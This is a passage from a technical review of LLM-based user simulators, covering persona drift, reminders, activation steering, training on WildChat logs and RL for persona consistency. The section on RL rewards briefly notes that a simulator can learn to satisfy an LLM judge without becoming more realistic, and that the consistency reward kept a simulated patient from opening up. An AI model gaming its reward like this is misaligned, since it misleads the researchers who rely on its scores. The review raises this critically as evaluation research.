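- One group received a tailored correction whenever the score had moved far enough. A separate model read the recent messages and the ratings, then wrote two to four sentences about what to change.

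The software inserted each reminder as a separate message before the student's next reply and deleted it afterward. The friend never saw the reminders. The table gives the average scores at the first and last ratings, and how fast the score fell after the second rating, when the reminders could first take effect.

| Condition | First score | Last score | Points lost per rating | Reduction in rate |
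|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Tailored correction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

Every reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Even with the full persona repeated, the student lost about half of its initial score. In the pooled data, repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a short reminder. When Leins and colleagues analysed the two symptom levels separately, that advantage was no longer statistically reliable, and short reminders had no reliable effect on the students with moderate symptoms.

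The effect of a reminder also faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by about 5 points between ratings with no reminder in between. With one, it fell by 0.6 points for the short version and rose by 0.8 for the full persona. More reminders helped little. When Leins and colleagues tried five reminders instead of three in separate runs, the total loss shrank only from about 16 points to 14 for short reminders, and hardly at all for the full persona. If each reminder held the score steady, the added reminders should have nearly stopped the fall. Reminders seem to return the simulator to a middling level rather than to its starting level.

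#### Waiting for drift before correcting it

Correcting drift only when it was detected didn't work better here than correcting it on a fixed schedule. The software intervened when the score had moved by about 4.3 points since the first rating, and scores fell so fast that this happened at almost every opportunity. Half of the conversations with short reminders received all five possible reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Despite the extra reminders, the overall rate of decline didn't differ reliably between the two schedules (p = 0.77).

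A higher threshold might be more selective, but it would also let the simulator drift further before it is corrected. A fixed schedule also has an advantage for comparing tested models. With drift-triggered reminders, a tested model that provokes more drift would face a simulator that receives more reminders, so the models would be tested under different conditions.

#### What the 87% measures

The tailored corrections had by far the largest effect, but the 87% figure describes the rate of decline after the second rating. Over the whole conversation, the student lost 7.7 points, compared with 19.9 without reminders, a reduction of about 61%. Based on the fitted rates, roughly 6 of those points were lost before the first correction could take effect. Starting the corrections after the first few messages might therefore prevent most of the remaining loss, although Leins and colleagues didn't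 test this.

A more serious problem is that the corrections were based on the same questionnaire that measured the outcome. The model writing them received a table of all 18 items, with each item's current score and, as the target, its score at the first rating. If the student had stopped fidgeting, the correction could tell it to fidget again, which would directly raise the next score. The data therefore can't show whether the student portrayed the persona more faithfully or only matched the questionnaire better. A fairer test would score the conversations with a different questionnaire, or have people who haven't seen the items compare the student with its description.

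The target was also the model's own behaviour in its first messages, not a standard derived from the persona, so a student who began as a caricature would be helped to stay one. The tailored condition also differed from the others in several ways at once, since it used an extra model, recent dialogue and freshly written text. For these reasons, Leins and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

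Part of the fall in the score may be realistic. Each rating covered only two of the student's messages, and real students probably don't show a full range of symptoms every time they talk about homework. Without ratings of real conversations, it isn't clear how much of the decline is unrealistic. The same four models that played the student also gave all of the ratings, although their ratings agreed closely.

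The partner in this study was an attentive friend who asked questions, not a chat assistant, and the measure was visible symptoms, so the study doesn't show whether reminders prevent a simulated user from giving advice or accepting a bad offer. Leins and colleagues suggest that in a task-based conversation, the partner's requests may keep bringing the user's goal back into the text, which could explain why drift levelled off in Dongre and colleagues' study but continued to the last message here.

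### Steering the simulator's activations

With an open model, researchers can push the simulator towards the user's role from inside. Jeong and colleagues did this with their user-role direction, which leads from the assistant's viewpoint to the user's. While the model reads and writes, they change its activation h at one layer to

h̃ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is the direction, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.1, the added step is a tenth as long as the activation itself. They stopped at 0.3 because stronger steering degraded the simulator's behaviour.

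Steering greatly changed the style of single messages. The table shows how it changed the LLM judge's ratings of Qwen 3.5 9B's opening requests, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Steering at layer 11 | Brevity | Informality | Gradual release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user (α = 0.3) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant (α = 0.3) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

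The long request for help with flat-pack furniture became two short sentences asking for guidance. At the best layers, steering also scored higher than a prompt that asked for user-like messages, so it can change a habit that instructions only partly override. But the effect depends on the layer, and the average rating over all layers reached only 2.01 even at the highest strength.

The benefits were more mixed in full conversations. In the maths-tutoring test, steered simulators wrote more like real students, but they exaggerated the behaviour they had been told to show by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real students. This probably included confusion, since the simulators were playing confused, struggling students. Qwen already asked for clarification about twice as often as real students in this setting, so asking even more often would make it less realistic. Stronger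 steering also made simulators more willing to abandon conversations, but not much better at choosing when to do so.

Jeong and colleagues also warn that steering may obscure individual profiles, since the method applies the same adjustment to every token, whoever the simulated user is. A terse teenager and a retired solicitor who writes in full paragraphs would both end up with shorter, more casual messages, although only the teenager should write that way. In a study that needs varied users, steering could replace one uniform voice with another.

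Steering at a constant strength might not stop a decline over a long conversation. Qwen's activation along the user direction fell as messages accumulated, and constant steering could just start that fall from a higher level. Increasing the strength as the activation drops might help, but researchers would have to calibrate it for each persona.

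## Does training a model to play the user solve the problem?

Prompts, reminders and steering all work against habits that the model learned in post-training. Researchers can also change the model's weights so that it writes as a user by default. Some train it to imitate messages that real people sent to chatbots. Others reward it for staying in character, without using any human conversations.

### Learning from real users' messages

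Naous and colleagues trained UserLM, the simulator from the quiz, song and ending tests, to imitate the users in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Many of the English conversations were near-copies, with 81,196 coming from a single template. Removing the duplicates left 384,336 conversations, which the researchers then "flipped" so that UserLM learned to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's next reply.

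1. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted in general terms, without the details.
2. The researchers turned each conversation of K exchanges into K + 1 training examples. In the first, the model has only the summary and must write the opening message. In the following ones, it also has the conversation so far and must write the user's next message.
3. In the last example, the model has the whole conversation and must produce its end token.
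4. They trained two base Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 344,000 of the conversations. The rest, which came from other users, served for validation and testing.

The summary has a large effect. With it, the larger model's perplexity on messages from a different dataset was 7.42, and without it 14.92.

In the earlier tests, UserLM-8b usually kept to its role (93.95%) and its request (94.65%). Larger assistant models were not better simulators, but the larger UserLM beat the smaller one on all six of the study's tests, so size seems to help when a model trains on users' messages.

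### Training on short conversations

The tests of role and request stop at the user's second message, and UserLM's training data hardly go further. The 343,951 training conversations produced 1,047,930 examples, about three each, so the average conversation had only two user messages. Naous and colleagues also capped each training sequence at 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, which a few long assistant replies would fill. At its 30th message, UserLM would be working with far more text than any training sequence contained.

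Real chat logs contain few long conversations to train on. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues report that 91% of WildChat conversations last five exchanges or fewer. A team could train only on the longest logs, but people who send a chatbot 40 messages in one sitting may not be typical users.

### Rewarding a simulator for staying in character

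In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a patient, a student or a chat partner, and tested it in longer dialogues. They wanted to make simulated users less agreeable. Simulated patients with depression tend to become cheerful after a few messages from a therapist, and simulated students readily switch to whatever learning style is easiest to teach.

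They defined three measures of consistency. Let P be the simulator's persona and instructions, and r₁ to r_T its messages. An LLM judge J compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of messages that fit the persona, (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ).
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of messages after the first that contradict no earlier message, (1/(T−1)) Σ_{t≥2} min_{i<t} J(rᵢ, rₜ).
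- **Q&A consistency** uses K questions about the persona, such as how a patient feels in crowds. The judge compares the answer that follows from the persona, aₖ, with the answer that follows from the conversation up to message t, âₜ,ₖ. The score is (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜ,ₖ).

The line-to-line score can be high even after a simulator has lost its character, because its later messages may still agree with each other. In untrained Llama and Mistral models, this score rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell.

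In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Any of the three measures can supply the score. Abdulhai and colleagues used prompt-to-line consistency for the main training because it matched human judgments most reliably. After each simulator message, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether the message fitted the persona, and that judgment served as the score.

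Before this stage, the simulator learned to imitate about 39,000 lines of dialogue written by three small assistant models. The training therefore used no messages from real users and would not teach the simulator to write like one. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency at each stage.

| Simulated role | Untrained Llama | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
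| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that training reduced inconsistency by over 55% compared with the untrained Llama model. The reductions calculated from the table are larger. The share of inconsistent messages fell from 38% to 2% for the chat partner (a 95% reduction), from 18% to under 1% for the student (97%) and from 34% to 10% for the patient (72%). Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to imitation for the chat partner, while imitation alone made the patient more inconsistent.

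#### Sixty messages

The study also measured consistency in conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 messages. The trained student and chat partner scored 0.97 or above at every length. The trained patient's score fell from 0.953 in the shortest conversations to 0.877 in the longest, and the untrained patient's fell from 0.738 to 0.571.

Each of these scores is an average over a whole conversation, so it doesn't show how the simulator behaves near the end. If the longer conversations began like the shorter ones, we can estimate the score for the later messages by subtraction. For example, if a 20-message conversation averages 0.900 and its first 10 messages average 0.953, the last 10 would average 0.847.

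| Messages | Untrained patient | Trained patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 11–20 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 21–40 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 41–60 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

On this estimate, the trained patient got slightly worse after the opening and then held steady, while the untrained one kept getting worse. That would be a real improvement for a study of long conversations. The individual figures are rough, because each of the trained patient's scores comes from only about 10 conversations.

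The scores also come from the same measure that was used as the training reward. A simulator can learn to satisfy a judge without becoming more realistic, for instance by mentioning its symptoms in every message. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of a small sample support the gains. But they regenerated any message in which a speaker forgot its role, so the results are weak evidence about the assistant-like form of collapse. The conversations had fixed lengths, so they give no evidence about whether a simulator would end a conversation at the right time.

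#### A patient who never opens up

This reward can teach a simulator to keep a guarded persona from opening up, as one example in the study shows. Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager, hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes off a therapist's questions for several messages, then admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The judge marked this message as inconsistent with his persona.

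A real therapist would count the admission as progress. A simulator trained on such verdicts would learn to keep Henry from opening up, so he would respond the same way to a good therapist model and a bad one. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes. When GPT-4o-mini rated a few conversations with the trained simulators, the patient simulator scored 40% for adaptivity and the student simulator 75%.

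How much it matters that a simulated patient never changes depends on what the researchers want to measure. Such a patient can be used to test whether a chatbot drifts over 60 messages, but it cannot show whether the chatbot helps.

### Practising on a simulator

If trained simulators resemble people more closely, an assistant that practises on them should do better with people. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each in conversation with a different simulator. They used the same judges and scoring guide for every copy.

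All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. One had a plain instruction to play a user. Another began with a real user's opening message, and a third had a prompt describing a manner, such as impatience. The fourth was fine-tuned on WildChat using much the same method as UserLM.

Then 283 people worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side for at least five exchanges, choosing the better reply each time. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the original assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the prompted simulator.

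The ranking was similar on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations. The original assistant satisfied 51.1% of the items on the benchmark's checklists. After training with the prompted simulators, it satisfied between 53.6% and 57.7%, and after training with the fine-tuned one, 61.5%. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain prompted one was largest in creative writing and role play, and the two did not differ reliably in maths or coding.

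#### Bigger simulators

Suh and colleagues conclude that scaling up the simulator helps only if it is fine-tuned. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% on WildBench. With prompted simulators on the newer Qwen3 models, the scores were 57.5% at 14 billion parameters and 59.2% at 32 billion, a gain they don't count as statistically significant. The difference is one of degree, since going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added 3.3 points with fine-tuned simulators and 1.7 with prompted ones. Training with the largest prompted simulator still produced a lower score than training with the smallest fine-tuned one.

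#### What a prompted simulator hides

A team that trains and tests an assistant with the same prompted simulator would miss the problem. When the prompted simulator played the user in tests, assistants trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, and those trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, their scores were 72.9 and 82.5, respectively.

The simulator also affected whether the assistants seemed to get worse during a conversation. Scores fell in later exchanges when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, and fell faster for an assistant that had been trained with a prompted simulator. They stayed roughly flat when that prompted simulator played the user.

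This doesn't establish which curve is more accurate. Real users' follow-ups may be harder to answer, as Suh and colleagues believe, but a fine-tuned simulator could also become less coherent as the conversation goes on. The study's conversations had at most five exchanges, and it didn't measure role collapse.

### Using a base model as it is

Training a simulator may be partly unnecessary if a base model can already write like a user. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that it can. A base model learns from text by a huge number of authors. To predict how a conversation continues, it has to work out what kind of person is speaking. They write the distribution of human messages as

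p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where u is the next message, c the conversation so far and z the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. Post-training narrows the range of z to a single helpful speaker, so the assistant's voice comes through whoever the model is supposed to be playing.

In a comparison on five sets of conversations, base models and their assistant versions each wrote the next human message. On a scale where 1 means the models' messages are indistinguishable from the real ones, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and chatbot conversations, and the assistant versions scored much lower.

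In one travel-planning task, the user has a private list of preferences, and the other speaker opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the base model both said they were doing well. The assistant version said it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, an annotating model found 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message from assistant versions, compared with about one from people and base models.

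This seems to conflict with the UserLM researchers' finding that base models with no further training predicted users' messages worse than assistant models did. The studies used different measures. The input format may also matter, because Kang and colleagues gave the base models the dialogue as plain text, which is common in pretraining data.

#### Pairing it with a supervisor

Base models sometimes write messages that don't belong in the conversation, and Kang and colleagues say that these models may lose track of the speaker's intentions over long contexts. Their method has the base model write several candidate messages and an assistant model pick one without editing it, so the wording remains the base model's. The assistant model might still favour the politest candidate.

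The tandem kept almost all of the base model's resemblance to human text. In restaurant and hotel booking dialogues, its sequence of moves, such as requests and answers, was also the closest to that of people. In most of these tests, the simulator wrote only one message, continuing a real conversation. In use, a simulator has to continue from its own earlier messages, and once it loses an intention, it doesn't recover it. The tests therefore don't show whether the supervisor prevents goal forgetting over dozens of turns.

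### Simulators that also rate the assistant

A user may be dissatisfied without saying so. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply before each message. The assessment contains a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgment of whether the assistant followed the instruction, the type of reaction and a few words of feedback. In one example, the simulated user rates a reply 2 and notes that the assistant misunderstood the set-up, but tells the assistant only "try something different".

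In one study, base Gemma models of three sizes were trained on WildChat, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the hidden assessments for the real users. On 909 human-rated conversations, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes.

At every size, simulators with hidden assessments matched the timing of real users' criticism slightly less well than simulators trained only to write messages. A prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 79 against 69 to 73 for the simulators with hidden assessments. But Gemini had also labelled the real users' reactions and judged the simulators', so part of its lead may come from its judgments being consistent with its own labels.

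The clearest benefit is that training an assistant takes less computation. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained an assistant using the simulator's own ratings as the reward, which took less than half the computation of using a separate judge model. The assistant satisfied 41.4% of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 41.1% when trained with the judge and 28.8% before training.

Hidden ratings might also help to detect agreeable simulators. If a simulated user rates a reply 2 and then thanks the assistant warmly, its message does not match its rating. Some real users are polite about replies they dislike, so a detector would have to look for a larger mismatch than real users show.

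### The costs of a trained simulator

Small trained simulators are noisy. The UserLM researchers found the model's unfiltered messages too poor for whole conversations about maths and coding problems. They blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, discarded messages of fewer than 3 or more than 25 words, and regenerated any message that repeated an earlier one or copied the task. They also blocked the token that ends the conversation, so the experiment did not test whether the model could stop at the right time. They expect larger models to need fewer of these rules.

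A trained simulator is also harder to keep on task, as UserLM-8b's added demands and omissions showed. In the maths problems, where every piece of information was necessary, a prompted GPT-4o conveyed 97% of the information and UserLM-8b 77%. The assistant scored 85% with GPT-4o as the user and 46% with UserLM-8b. In coding, where the two simulators conveyed about the same amount (79% and 77%), the score fell only from 70% to 63%. Much of the overall drop with the more realistic user may therefore come from facts that the assistant never received. Real users leave things out too, but if the resulting answers are marked wrong, the benchmark score partly reflects the user's omissions.

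Researchers have even less control over the persona. UserLM takes a general statement of intent and otherwise imitates users in general, so a researcher can't ask it to play a retired teacher who distrusts doctors. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits wouldn't define one person, because two runs with the same list can produce incompatible details. They recommend giving the model a long life story as context or adding each new detail to the input as it appears. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, trained a separate simulator for each of five real people, using about 1,000 logged messages from each.

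Few teams have logs like that, particularly for patients or people in distress. Logs also become outdated. Suh and colleagues used WildChat data from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and those people may write differently to current assistants. An assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still scored highest against a second simulator trained on later logs, which suggests that some of what the first simulator learned carries over.

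Reinforcement learning for consistency needs no logs and can work with any written persona, but it can also produce a rigid patient like Henry. A team could combine the methods by starting from a simulator that imitates real users, then rewarding it for keeping its persona and goal over 60 messages. The judge would have to let the simulated user change its mind when something in the conversation prompted it. Abdulhai and colleagues leave that kind of judgment to future work.
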